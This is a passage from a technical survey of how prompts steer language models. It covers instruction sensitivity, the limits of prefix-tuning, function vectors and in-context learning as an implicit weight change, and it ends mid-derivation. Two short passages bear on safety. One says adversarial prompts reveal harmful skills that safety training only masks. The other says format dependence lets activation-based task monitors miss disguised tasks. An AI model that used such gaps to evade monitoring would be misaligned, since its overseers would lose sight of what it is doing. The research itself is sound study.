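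Post-training does not remove the effect. With the same plain prompt format, the gap between balanced and identical labels was 52 to 87 points in post-trained models. Putting the prompt into the usual chat format reduced the gap to 18 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but the benefit varied between model families. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) reports that even one demonstration can matter in tasks that ask whether one text follows from another. Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 did best on all three datasets when the single demonstration was a case where one text did follow from the other, while Mistral showed no such pattern.

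Min and colleagues suspected that correct answers might also be unnecessary for tasks with open-ended outputs, but later evidence from speech counts against this. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) describes shuffling the answers among audio clips in prompts for two models that accept sound. The models kept to the required format just as well, and their recognition of emotions hardly changed, but their transcriptions became noticeably worse. Even with the wrong answers, demonstrations can show a model the short list of emotions to choose from. Transcription has no such list, so a demonstration with the wrong transcript may be much less useful.

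### Instructions that describe the wrong task

Similar doubts arose about instructions. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) studied natural language inference, in which a model reads two passages and decides whether the first entails the second. They wrote more than 30 templates for presenting the passages. Some gave a proper instruction, such as "Are we justified in saying that…?" Others asked about something else, inserted an irrelevant sentence or added no words.

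Their clearest result comes from T0++, a model with 11 billion weights whose post-training covered many tasks but not this one. With no demonstrations, it scored 78% both with a proper instruction and when the prompt instead asked "Is that grammatically correct?" All the passages were grammatical, so a model that answered this question would have said yes every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ still scored 72% when the prompt had a remark about Middle English inflections between the passages.

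Across all templates, T0++ did significantly better with proper instructions than with misleading or irrelevant ones, and it was the only model to distinguish every category without demonstrations. GPT-3 received 16 demonstrations with each template and performed about equally well with every template except those that added no words. The demonstrations could have made the task clear regardless of the instruction, so this result is weaker evidence that GPT-3 ignores instructions.

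In Webson and Pavlick's experiments, the choice of answer words mattered more than the instruction. In one comparison, swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no" reduced median accuracy by 22 points. A template that asked whether the paragraph starts with "the", but used "yes" and "no" as answers, did better than a proper instruction that used "cat" and "dog". Webson and Pavlick were updating the models' weights on small sets of examples, so these comparisons measure how quickly a model learns with a given prompt, not how the prompt affects a model whose weights are fixed.

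Later models respond more visibly to what an instruction means. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked three post-trained models to label the same pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral, using four instructions that differed only in emphasis. Across the four instructions, SmolLM2-1.7B gave more than one label to 57% of the pairs, Mistral-7B to 35% and Qwen3-4B to 24%.

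Most of these changes were toward the label the instruction emphasised, whether or not that improved accuracy. With a neutral instruction, Mistral-7B found 19% of the contradictions and had an overall accuracy of 62%. An instruction to look for contradictions raised these figures to 45% and 71%. An instruction to look for missing information made it find nearly all the neutral pairs but only 1% of the contradictions, and accuracy fell to 52%. The instruction acted much like the label biases Zhao and colleagues described, except that its meaning determined which label the model favoured. However, emphasising entailment made Mistral-7B choose "entailment" slightly less often.

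These findings probably differ from the large gains from instructions that Davidson and colleagues measured because an instruction adds less when the input and the answer words already narrow the options. A bare query such as "Egypt" gives the model little other information about the task, while two related passages followed by a choice between "yes" and "no" already suggest a question about whether the passages agree.

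### How a prompt moves the whole response distribution

Label experiments cover only a few words, whereas Oyama and colleagues compare the log-probabilities of whole responses. They list these for a large set of prompts, before and after making the same edit to every prompt, and call the difference between the two lists a prompt shift. With the original prompts, Qwen2.5-7B gave the responses in one set an average log-probability of −188.5, which was 78.5 higher than with an empty prompt.

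The effects of the two edits, repeating the prompt and appending "Let's think step by step", nearly add up for these full lists as well as for the averages. The sum of the separate shifts predicts the combined shift with a median relative error of 0.062. This figure makes the prediction look more accurate than it is, because the denominator also includes how far each model already was from the average model before any edit. In a more practical check using benchmark scores from 485 models, the sum of the two separate score changes correlated with the combined change at 0.84 to 0.92, depending on the benchmark.

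Zhao and colleagues' correction removes shifts that add a constant to a log-probability, so additive shifts fit the idea of a prompt as a bias, but they don't favour it over the alternatives. Oyama and colleagues note that additivity follows whenever a linear approximation describes the changes well, and such an approximation could describe small changes well whatever causes them.

### What a prefix does to an attention head

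*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) analyses how prefix-tuning works. This method extends the soft prompt by placing tuned vectors before the input at every layer instead of only the first. Any ordinary prompt is equivalent to some soft prompt, and any soft prompt is equivalent to some prefix, so a limit on what prefixes can do also applies to prompts.

An attention head computes a score sⱼ for each token j of the content, based on the vectors at that token and at the current position. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

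weight on j = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(sᵣ)

A prefix of one vector, with score s₀, adds exp(s₀) to the denominator and leaves exp(sⱼ) unchanged. If a is the share of attention that now goes to the prefix, then

new weight on j = (1 − a) × old weight on j

The head's output is the sum of the weights times a value vector computed from each token. Writing v₀ for the prefix's value vector gives

new output = a × v₀ + (1 − a) × old output

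Suppose two content tokens have exp(s) values of 3 and 2, so their attention weights are 0.6 and 0.4. A prefix with exp(s₀) = 5 takes half of the attention, so a = 0.5 and the content weights fall to 0.3 and 0.2, still in a ratio of 3 to 2. If the value vectors of the content tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the old output is (0.6, 0.4). With v₀ = (2, −1), the new output is (1.3, −0.3), halfway between the old output and v₀. The content affects how far the output moves toward v₀, through a, but doesn't change v₀.

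Fine-tuning the model's weights has no such restriction because it can change the matrices that produce the scores. The same two tokens could then end up with attention weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

If the prompt has several tokens, the fixed vector in this example becomes a mixture of their value vectors, and the proportions can differ from one query to the next. The proportions hardly varied in the prefixes that Petrov and colleagues tuned. They might vary more in a prompt full of demonstrations, because a head could attend to different demonstrations for different queries. Even then, the relative weights of the content tokens in that layer would stay the same.

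### Sorting numbers with a tuned prefix

Petrov and colleagues tested the practical consequences on small transformers. They trained a network with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did perfectly 91% of the time. They then tried to make it sort in descending order. Fine-tuning all the weights gave 85% accuracy, and a tuned prefix gave 0%. The original network attended to the smallest digits first. Fine-tuning reversed this, whereas the prefix could only reduce the attention on every digit by the same factor.

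Prefixes did much better when the network already had the skill. The researchers trained another one-layer network, with four heads, on an equal mixture of four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding 1 to each digit and adding 2. Nothing in the input indicated the task, so the network got each one right about a quarter of the time. A prefix of a single vector raised accuracy to between 90% and 98% on whichever task they chose. Their explanation is that the attention layer works out all four answers in parallel, and the prefix's bias causes the next part of the network to select one.

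They also pretrained deeper networks on these four tasks and tried two new tasks. One was to sort upward and then add 1, which combines two familiar skills. The other was to replace each digit with the number of times it occurs, so that 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. A dash in the table means they give no figure.

| Pretraining | New target | Tuned prefix | Tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending sort, 1 layer | Descending sort | 0% | 85% |
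| Four tasks, 40 layers | Ascending sort, then add 1 | 93% | – |
| Four tasks, 40 layers | Count repeats | 1% | – |
| Four tasks, 4 layers | Count repeats | 0% | 92% |

The LoRA in the last row had exactly as many trainable parameters as the prefix, so the prefix did not fail for lack of parameters. A transformer with two layers and two heads can count repeats exactly, so the task isn't inherently hard either.

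These results show that a prefix can select and combine existing skills, and they are consistent with the idea that it cannot create new ones. The evidence for that limit is strongest in the one-layer sorting network, where the attention result applies directly. The search found no prefix that makes the deeper networks count repeats, but one may still exist.

### Counting what a prompt can specify

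A separate argument needs no assumptions about attention. If a deterministic model receives a one-token prompt followed by a one-token input, and responds with one token, then a vocabulary of V tokens lets the prompt select at most V different maps from inputs to outputs. There are V^V possible maps, because each of the V inputs can have any of V outputs. With a vocabulary of three tokens, the prompt can select at most 3 of the 27 maps.

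A tuned vector is not subject to this limit because it can take infinitely many values. Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer in which one such vector selects any of the V to the power V maps by storing the correct output for every input as a list of fractions. The attention result still holds for this network, but its attention never needs to change because the network only looks up the relevant entry. Transformers that learn from ordinary text are not built this way, but vectors also give more control over them than tokens do. When the researchers prompted LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens, they got 24,426 distinct completions. By tuning a single vector, they found 46,812 distinct ten-token sequences without exhausting the possibilities.

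The counting argument constrains short prompts more than long ones. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V to the power n possible prompts of n tokens, so for one-token inputs the count rules out full control only when n is smaller than V. If the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, a prompt of 32,000 tokens would be long enough to list the desired output for every one-token input, and many current models accept prompts of that length. The required list grows very quickly with longer inputs. However, most of the maps in the count are arbitrary lookup tables that nobody would want, so the argument doesn't show that any particular useful task is out of reach.

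### What changes in a deep network

The attention result assumes that the content vectors entering a layer stay the same when the prompt is added. This is true only in the first layer, where Petrov and colleagues confirmed the predicted pattern in LLaMA. After that layer, the vector at "Egypt" contains some of v₀, so the next layer computes its scores from different vectors.

Petrov and colleagues acknowledge this and work out the effect for two attention layers with nothing between them. In the second layer, the score between the current position and token j becomes a sum of four terms. One is the original score, scaled down, and another is the product of the two prefix shares and a fixed number. The other two come from comparing the prefix's contribution with the current position's content and with token j's content. The comparison with token j can change the ratio between tokens. In the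 earlier example, suppose it adds 1 to the second token's score and nothing else changes. The exponentials go from 3 and 2 to 3 and 5.4, and the weights go from 0.6 and 0.4 to about 0.36 and 0.64, so the head now favours the second token.

So a prompt can redirect attention, starting from the second layer. Petrov and colleagues argue that it can still do so in fewer ways than fine-tuning can. Each new term in the attention score depends on the content at only one position, while fine-tuning can also change how the content at two positions combines. However, they derive this restriction for a network without the feed-forward layers and other components found between attention layers in a real transformer, and they say that how far their limits apply to large pretrained models remains an open question. They later proved that, for suitably chosen weights, a transformer with a prefix can approximate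 any function from one sequence to another.

Larger models do show shifts in attention. In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tuned prefixes for Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B and examined the attention weights in the last layer. After they removed the prefix positions and rescaled the rest, the patterns still differed markedly from those of the original models. Rescaling would have restored the original patterns if the one-layer result held throughout the network.

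The evidence for this is thin, since the comparison used one example from each of two datasets. Wang and colleagues also measured how similar the activations in layer 18 of Qwen2.5-3B remained to the original ones, on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity fell from 0.88 with 16 prefix vectors to 0.82 with 32 and 0.80 with 64. They treat this as an approximate measure of changed attention, but it can't distinguish between the two explanations, because adding a fixed vector to the activations would also make them less similar without changing any attention ratio. The heat maps test the claim more directly.

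Redirecting attention did not make the prefixes effective. With one training example per class, Llama-2-7B reached 21% on a test of reasoning about dates with a tuned prefix and 67% with LoRA. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to a trade-off that follows from the equation for a head's output. The larger the prefix's share of attention, a, the more the prefix influences the output and the less the input contributes. In the example above, the prefix took half of the attention because its exponential of 5 matched the content's total of 5. If a longer input brought the content's total to 95, the same prefix would take 5%.

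How strictly prompts are limited to existing skills also matters for safety. Petrov and colleagues reason that if a prompt can't create a skill, a model that behaves harmfully under an adversarial prompt must already have had the harmful skill. They infer that current safety training masks such skills instead of removing them. They may well be right, but for large models, the premise that a prompt can't create a skill rests on results from very small networks and on a derivation that holds exactly only in the first layer.

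## The view that a prompt writes a task representation into the activations

Information from a prompt can reach the final position only through attention heads. On the task-representation view, the heads carry a compact code for the task, such as "give the capital", and later layers apply that code to the query. For this view to be correct, reading a prompt must leave a task code in the activations, and that code must drive the answer. A pattern that differs between tasks would support only the first of these claims, because a network can contain information that it never uses. Most of the evidence therefore comes from interventions, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another and measure how the output changes.

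### Task vectors

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) proposed that in-context learning has two stages. Early layers turn the demonstrations into a task vector that doesn't depend on the query, and the remaining layers compute the answer using only this vector and the query. A transformer doesn't have to work this way, because every layer can attend to the demonstrations and the query together.

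One of their prompts is "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model should complete with "Yellow". To keep information about corn out of the task vector, they replaced corn with an unrelated query, plum, and recorded the vector at the last arrow after a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" without demonstrations and overwrote the arrow's vector at the same layer with the recorded one, so the model could get the task only from that vector.

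Across 18 simple tasks and seven open models, this procedure kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy that full demonstrations gave. With the query alone, the models reached only 10% to 20%. The best layer for the transfer was at a similar intermediate depth in every model.

Hendel and colleagues also tested what happens when the vector and the prompt conflict. They gave a model demonstrations of one task, such as naming the next letter of the alphabet, and inserted the vector for another, such as converting a letter to upper case. The model performed the vector's task 77% of the time with this pair of tasks, and 78% and 95% of the time with two other pairs. The test slightly favored the vector, because inserting it erased whatever the demonstrations had contributed at that position.

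When the researchers converted task vectors into word scores with the model's final output matrix, some of the top words described the task. For the capitals task in LLaMA-13B, the top words included "Paris", "capital" and "cities". However, the tasks all had one-token answers, and the experiments don't show how the model builds or uses the vector.

### Extracting a function vector

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, written independently at about the same time, traces the task code to particular attention heads. For the task of naming capitals, the procedure is as follows.

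1. Collect prompts with demonstrations that the model answers correctly. For each attention head, average its output at the final position over these prompts.
2. Shuffle the answers in the demonstrations, so that Japan might go with Santiago and Chile with Paris. The model is now less likely to answer "Cairo" for Egypt.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. Record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
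4. Repeat this for every head, over many shuffled prompts and many tasks, and rank the heads by their average gain.
5. Add up the step 1 averages of the top heads. The sum is the function vector for capitals.
6. Add the function vector to the residual stream at the final position of a prompt that contains only a query.

Steps 3 and 5 can be written as

gain of head h = p(correct | shuffled prompt, h replaced) − p(correct | shuffled prompt)

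function vector = Σₕ (average output of h on the task), summed over the top heads

If a shuffled prompt gives "Cairo" a probability of 0.10, and replacing one head's output raises this to 0.16, that head's gain on the prompt is 0.06. The ranking uses each head's average gain over all tasks, so the same heads supply every function vector and only their outputs differ. The researchers used 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and 100 of the 5,120 heads in the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2. The 10 heads in GPT-J are mostly in early-middle layers and attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations.

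Choosing specific heads raises accuracy much more than a simpler method, which averages the whole activation vector at the final position and adds the average to the new prompt's activations. Across six tasks, the simpler method raised GPT-J's accuracy on bare queries from 5.5% to 9.5%, whereas function vectors raised it to 57.5%. For the larger Llama 2, function vectors raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers.

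The vectors worked even better when the prompt contained demonstrations with shuffled answers, raising GPT-J's accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8%. Such demonstrations still show the layout and the kind of answer to expect, as in the experiments by Min and colleagues, and the function vector may convey these less well than the task itself.

### What a function vector triggers

A function vector might work just by making certain words more likely, which would fit the view that prompts only bias a model toward existing answers. When GPT-J's vector for capitals is decoded into word scores, "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid" score highly. To test this explanation, the researchers built substitute vectors that decoded to the same top 100 words in the same proportions but could otherwise differ from the originals.

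On capitals, the substitute vector gave 58% accuracy, compared with 83% for the real vector, although its result varied widely between runs. On antonyms, accuracy fell from 48% with the real vector to 5% with the substitute. Raising the probability of city names may therefore explain much of the effect on capitals, but a similar explanation fails for antonyms, where the correct word depends entirely on the query.

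Function vectors have strong effects when added in early and middle layers but much weaker effects in late layers. A vector that only promoted words should also work when added near the output, so function vectors seem to trigger computations that later layers carry out.

A function vector also works in text very different from the prompts it came from. When GPT-J continues a sentence such as "The word 'x' means", it produces an antonym 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55% of the time with it. The English–French vector sometimes makes the model translate the rest of the sentence as well as the word, so it encodes more than the one-word translation task in the demonstrations.

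Some vectors can even be combined by arithmetic. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to repeat the first item, another to repeat the last, and another to give the capital of the first. The researchers built a vector for giving the capital of the last item from the other three:

last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

With this vector, GPT-J reached 60% accuracy, compared with 32% when given ten demonstrations of the task and 15% with a vector extracted directly from such demonstrations. For the antonym of the last item, the same arithmetic gave only 7% accuracy, compared with 25% with demonstrations. Selecting an item and transforming it may be more separable operations in some tasks than in others.

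### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Before function vectors, the leading mechanistic explanation of in-context learning was the induction head. If "Barack Obama" occurs early in a text and "Barack" appears again later, an induction head at the second "Barack" attends to the token that followed the first and makes "Obama" more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that, in both small and large models, such heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, not just in literal copying. Literal copying could not produce "Cairo" from the Egypt prompt, because neither Egypt nor Cairo occurs in the demonstrations.

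Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with up to seven billion weights. To identify induction heads, they gave each model a random sequence of 50 tokens followed by the same sequence again, and measured how much each head, during the repeat, attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. They identified function-vector heads by how much each head raised the correct answer's probability, as above.

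The top 2% of heads on each measure were mostly different. In seven of the models the two groups did not overlap at all, and in the others they shared 5% to 15%. The two scores were still related, since function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction measure. Earlier studies had removed induction heads, seen in-context learning get worse, and concluded that induction was responsible. Because the scores are related, some of the removed heads may also have carried function vectors.

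To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of selected heads with their averages, which removes most task information. When they did this to induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, accuracy in models with more than a billion weights fell no more than it did when they replaced randomly chosen heads. Replacing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large loss in accuracy. The difference grew with model size, and in the smallest model, with 70 million weights, the two groups mattered about equally.

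Part of this result comes from how the heads were chosen. Function-vector heads were selected for their effect on answers and induction heads for an attention pattern on random tokens, so the function-vector heads had an advantage in a test of answers. Selecting heads on 26 tasks and testing on 19 others reduced this problem. Earlier work had also measured in-context learning differently, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On this measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights.

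In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as strong induction heads and lost that behaviour as they developed their new role, and no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that a more abstract mechanism develops from the simpler one of copying, but this does not explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores.

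### Demonstrations and instructions

If the code stands for the task itself, it should not matter how the prompt conveys the task. Davidson and colleagues tested this by extracting function vectors from instructions. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so for the uninformative prompts in step 2 they used word sequences about as probable as the instruction, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks. They found similar heads with all three.

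Instruction vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. However, instructions and demonstrations depended mostly on different heads. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations had 7 in common in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B, in both the base and post-trained versions. This overlap is still far more than chance would produce, since two random lists of 20 from Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average.

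Adding both vectors to the same prompt usually gave higher accuracy than adding either one alone. For some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain came from changing the activations more strongly rather than from combining different information.

In a further comparison, heads were chosen with one kind of prompt and their outputs were taken from the other. Heads chosen with instructions generally supplied useful vectors when the model read demonstrations, but heads chosen with demonstrations were less useful when it read instructions. The individual heads for demonstrations also had larger gains, which suggests that the representation of an instruction is more spread out across the network. Keeping only 20 heads would then miss more of that representation, which may partly explain the small overlap.

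Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a common representation. They looked only for function vectors, in models with up to eight billion weights, and a common representation could take another form.

### One concept in several formats

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, looked for such a shared code in versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with 7 to 72 billion weights. They tested seven concepts, including antonyms, plurals and causes with their effects. They presented each concept in open-ended English questions, open-ended questions in another language, and English multiple-choice questions.

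Function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In Llama-3.1-70B, vectors from prompts with the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction. The format therefore affected these vectors more than the concept did.

The researchers then searched for heads that represent a prompt's concept independently of its format. They compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts from a set of 1,050. A head scored highly if prompts about the same concept produced similar outputs even when their formats differed. The researchers summed the outputs of the highest-scoring heads, or concept heads, to get what they call a concept vector. Concept heads and function-vector heads lie in similar layers, but the top 20 of each had at most four heads in common in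 any model.

To compare the vectors, the experiment used ambiguous prompts with three antonym pairs followed by two English–French translations. With "salty" as the query, Llama-3.1-70B gave a probability of 49% to "sa", the start of the French word for salty, and only 2% to "sweet". The experiment then added vectors for the antonym concept, taken from prompts in each format.

| Vector added | Format it came from | Tokens that gained most, in percentage points |
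|---|---|---|
| Function vector | Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 |
| Function vector | Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 |
| Function vector | Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 |
| Concept vector | Open-ended English | "sweet" +49 |
| Concept vector | Open-ended French | "sweet" +54 |
| Concept vector | Multiple choice | "sweet" +35 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" begin French words for sweet, so the French function vector produced an antonym in the language of the prompts it came from. The multiple-choice vector produced the bracket that comes before an answer letter. Both results fit the tasks in those prompts, which include writing a French word or choosing a letter. The results rule out the possibility that the function vector represents only "antonym".

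They also limit the earlier claim that function vectors work in any context. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, the vectors did transfer to 20 other prompt templates, averaging 40% accuracy on bare queries in GPT-J, compared with 57.5% for the original template. But those templates varied only the punctuation and labels around each pair, and all still required an open-ended answer.

Concept vectors are more consistent than function vectors, but they usually produced smaller gains than function vectors from the matching format. They had almost no effect on bare queries, and replacing the outputs of single heads in corrupted prompts did not show that the concept heads were important. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that a concept vector can strengthen a concept already present in the prompt, while a function vector can start the task even when the concept is absent. The format-independent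 code therefore exists, but there is little evidence that it drives ordinary in-context learning.

### Heads that suppress the correct answer

Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, reports that some task-sensitive heads work against the answer, although adding up the outputs of the top heads suggests that they all work toward it. Each prompt contained four pairs of digits labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, then an unlabelled pair. Under one rule, the label was A if the digits added up to more than 7.

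Wang first selected heads whose contribution to the two labels changed when the labels in the demonstrations were shuffled. He then compared prompts with the same query but different rules to see whether each head supported or opposed the correct label. Finally, he set the outputs of each group to zero on new prompts. Zeroing the opposing heads raised accuracy in all six combinations of model and rule type, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

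The supporting and opposing heads can cancel each other's effects. In Pythia-410M, on one type of rule, removing the supporting heads lowered the log-odds of the correct label by 0.25 on average. Removing the opposing heads raised them by 0.29, and removing both groups left them unchanged. A researcher who removed both groups together would wrongly conclude that these heads didn't matter.

The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret. The models had at most 1.4 billion weights and initially answered only 54.6% to 60.8% of these two-option questions correctly. Removing the *supporting* heads also raised accuracy on one type of rule in all three models when Wang replaced head outputs with their averages instead of zero. Some of the gains may therefore come from disrupting a poor strategy. Wang also chose the heads by different criteria from those of the standard function-vector procedure,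 and it is not known how much the two selections would overlap.

A head's role also depends on the task. One group of heads that opposed correct labels in the digit task supported correct antonyms. Removing it lowered the right word's score by 1.56, which cut that word's weight relative to the others to about a fifth. Removing the same group helped slightly on capitals. A label such as "function-vector head" therefore describes what a head does on a particular set of tasks, and the head may do something else on another.

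### What a single added vector cannot express

Even a perfect task code may be unable to replace the demonstrations if the model can use it only as one added vector. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) conjecture that an inserted task vector acts like a single demonstration blended from all the original ones. They derive this for transformers trained to infer a linear rule from examples. These transformers use linear attention, a simplified form in which attention weights don't have to add up to 1.

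Write xᵢ and yᵢ for the input and output of each demonstration. In the simplest case, up to a constant, such a transformer predicts

prediction for x = Σᵢ yᵢ × (xᵢ · x)

where the dot product measures how similar the query x is to each input. With one blended demonstration, which has input x̄ and output ȳ, the sum shrinks to

prediction for x = ȳ × (x̄ · x)

Every query now receives a multiple of the same vector ȳ. Mathematicians call such a mapping rank-one.

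Suppose the task is to swap two items, so that (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) and (0, 1) becomes (1, 0). With both demonstrations in the prompt, the first formula gives the right answer for each query. Averaging them gives x̄ = ȳ = (½, ½), and the second formula then returns (¼, ¼) for both queries, because the average doesn't preserve which input goes with which output.

Dong and colleagues used this reasoning to design one-to-one mappings that no rank-one predictor can compute, and confirmed that task vectors fail on them in real language models. Inserting several vectors into a prompt with demonstrations improved results across a range of tasks. The proof doesn't cover ordinary transformers. It also doesn't rule out a task vector that works for naming capitals, because a single demonstration, such as Japan paired with Tokyo, may be enough to indicate the task when the weights already contain the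 capitals.

In *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026) start from ordinary attention. Their equation for a head's output has the same form as the one that Petrov and colleagues used for prefixes:

output with demonstrations = w × (output without attending to them) + b

Here w is the share of attention that remains on the rest of the prompt, and b is the demonstrations' contribution to the head's output. The equation is exact for every input. Adding a fixed vector can approximate b but not the scaling by w. The researchers therefore averaged w and b over a few dozen prompts and applied the averages to new queries without demonstrations, at every layer and for every kind of token. They call the result a task operator.

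The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-8B, including two tasks on sequences and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Task | Query alone | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0% | 49% | 37% | 67% | 69% |
| Reverse a sequence | 0% | 9% | 21% | 60% | 67% |
| Remove duplicates | 0% | 9% | 57% | 66% | 77% |
| GSM8K | 59% | 74% | 64% | 79% | 91% |

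The function vector removed duplicates fairly well here, but in Llama-3.1-8B both kinds of vector scored only 2% on this task and 6% on reversal. With eight demonstrations, the model scored 38% and 48%.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference partly to scaling and partly to where the intervention acts. The evidence for location is clearer. In Qwen3-4B, the operator's accuracy on reversal fell from 39% to 8% when they applied it only at the fixed template tokens and not at the sequence or the answer. When they tested scaling by removing it and refitting the added vectors, accuracy on translation fell from 67% to zero. But an ordinary task vector, which also involves no scaling, reached 44% on translation in the same model, so the refitted version does not show the best that added vectors can do.

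The amount of information a vector can hold doesn't seem to be the obstacle. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) describes tuning a single vector of 4,096 numbers, with no prompt, so that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would perform several tasks. One vector could encode nine tasks, the most tested, without measurable loss. But tuning can find vectors that no prompt would produce, so the result doesn't show how much information a prompt normally writes at one position.

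### How far a prompt retrieves a pretrained task

A stronger version of the task-representation view holds that a prompt aligns the model with a task representation that pretraining has already created. The best evidence that the representation comes from pretraining is from experiments that move vectors between models. Davidson and colleagues took instruction vectors from post-trained models and added them to the corresponding base models. Three base models improved substantially and came close to the accuracy that the vectors produced in the post-trained versions. These base models could already carry out the tasks once they received a suitable representation. Post-training seems to have improved the earlier step of turning an instruction into that representation. The vectors had little effect in the Llama-3.2 base models and sometimes made them slightly worse.

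The idea that each task has a single representation is harder to defend. Opiełka and colleagues propose that a function vector depends on both the function and the format, so "antonym in a multiple-choice question" and "antonym in an open-ended question" have different vectors. They suggest two possible roles for the more abstract concept vectors. Concept heads could detect the relation and pass it to function-vector heads, which carry it out, or they could be a redundant backup that ordinary prompts hardly use. No experiment has yet shown which explanation is correct.

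The connection with Bayesian inference is also incomplete. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (Chung, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a vector built from a prompt's own activations as a stand-in for the latent task. But a posterior can divide its probability among several tasks, and the standard extraction averages over prompts that the model has already answered correctly, so it reveals little about how a network would represent a four-to-one split between capitals and largest cities. Adding a vector from outside might also act more like a change in the prior than like new evidence. For tasks outside the training set, *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) proves that the space spanned by familiar task vectors can be too small to represent the required predictions.

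The dependence on format makes it harder to monitor what a model is doing. A detector trained to recognise a task from the activations that demonstrations produce might miss the same task when it is given as an instruction. Davidson and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with prompts that mix several forms or deliberately disguise the task.

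## The view that a prompt acts as a temporary change to the weights

Fine-tuning a model on a few worked examples can make it better at a task, and so can putting the same examples in its prompt. On the weight-change view, reading the examples amounts to training on them for the length of one prompt. The view's weaker claim is that a prompt affects the output exactly as some change to the weights would, which can be proved for almost all current transformers. Its stronger claim is that this change resembles the one that training on the examples would make. The good evidence for the stronger claim comes from small networks trained on artificial problems.

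### Regression inside a forward pass

The view grew out of work on linear regression, the problem of finding weights w such that w · x predicts a number y. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, moves w a small step in the direction that reduces the error on the examples fastest. If w starts at zero and the error is squared, one step with learning rate η gives w = η Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is then η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x). Apart from the factor η, this is the linear-attention formula that Dong and colleagues used to analyse task vectors. A single linear attention layer can therefore perform one step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). When they trained such a layer on randomly generated regression problems, it learned the weights they had worked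 out by hand, up to rescaling. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that one step is the best such a layer can do on these problems.

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek et al., 2022) proved that transformers with ordinary attention can also run gradient descent. But the paper's 16-layer transformer, trained on regression, made predictions much closer to those of ordinary least squares, which solves directly for the weights with the smallest squared error, than to those of one gradient step. The best-matching method changed with the network's depth and the noise in the data, and large networks approached the Bayesian ideal. So even on regression, a single gradient step describes only some networks.

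*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* extended the idea to language models. With linear attention, the demonstrations affect a head exactly as an added matrix would:

ΔW = Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ

Here kᵢ and vᵢ are two vectors that the head computes from each demonstration token using the model's weights, and the superscript T turns a column into a row. A gradient update has the same form, with the error on each training example in place of vᵢ, so the paper describes in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. However, the derivation doesn't require vᵢ to be an error, and the shared form doesn't show that the added matrix reduces any loss.

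### Deriving the equivalent weight change

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, dropped the restriction to linear attention by looking at what comes after it. In each block of a transformer, a feed-forward layer follows the attention layer and begins by multiplying the vector it receives by a weight matrix W. Write A(query) for the vector it receives at the query's position when the prompt contains only the query, and A(context, query) for the vector it receives when demonstrations or instructions come first. The aim is to find a change ΔW that makes up for the missing context:

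(W + ΔW) × A(query) = W × A(context, query)

Subtracting W × A(query) from both sides gives

ΔW × A(query) = W × (A(context, query) − A(query))

Many matrices satisfy this. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

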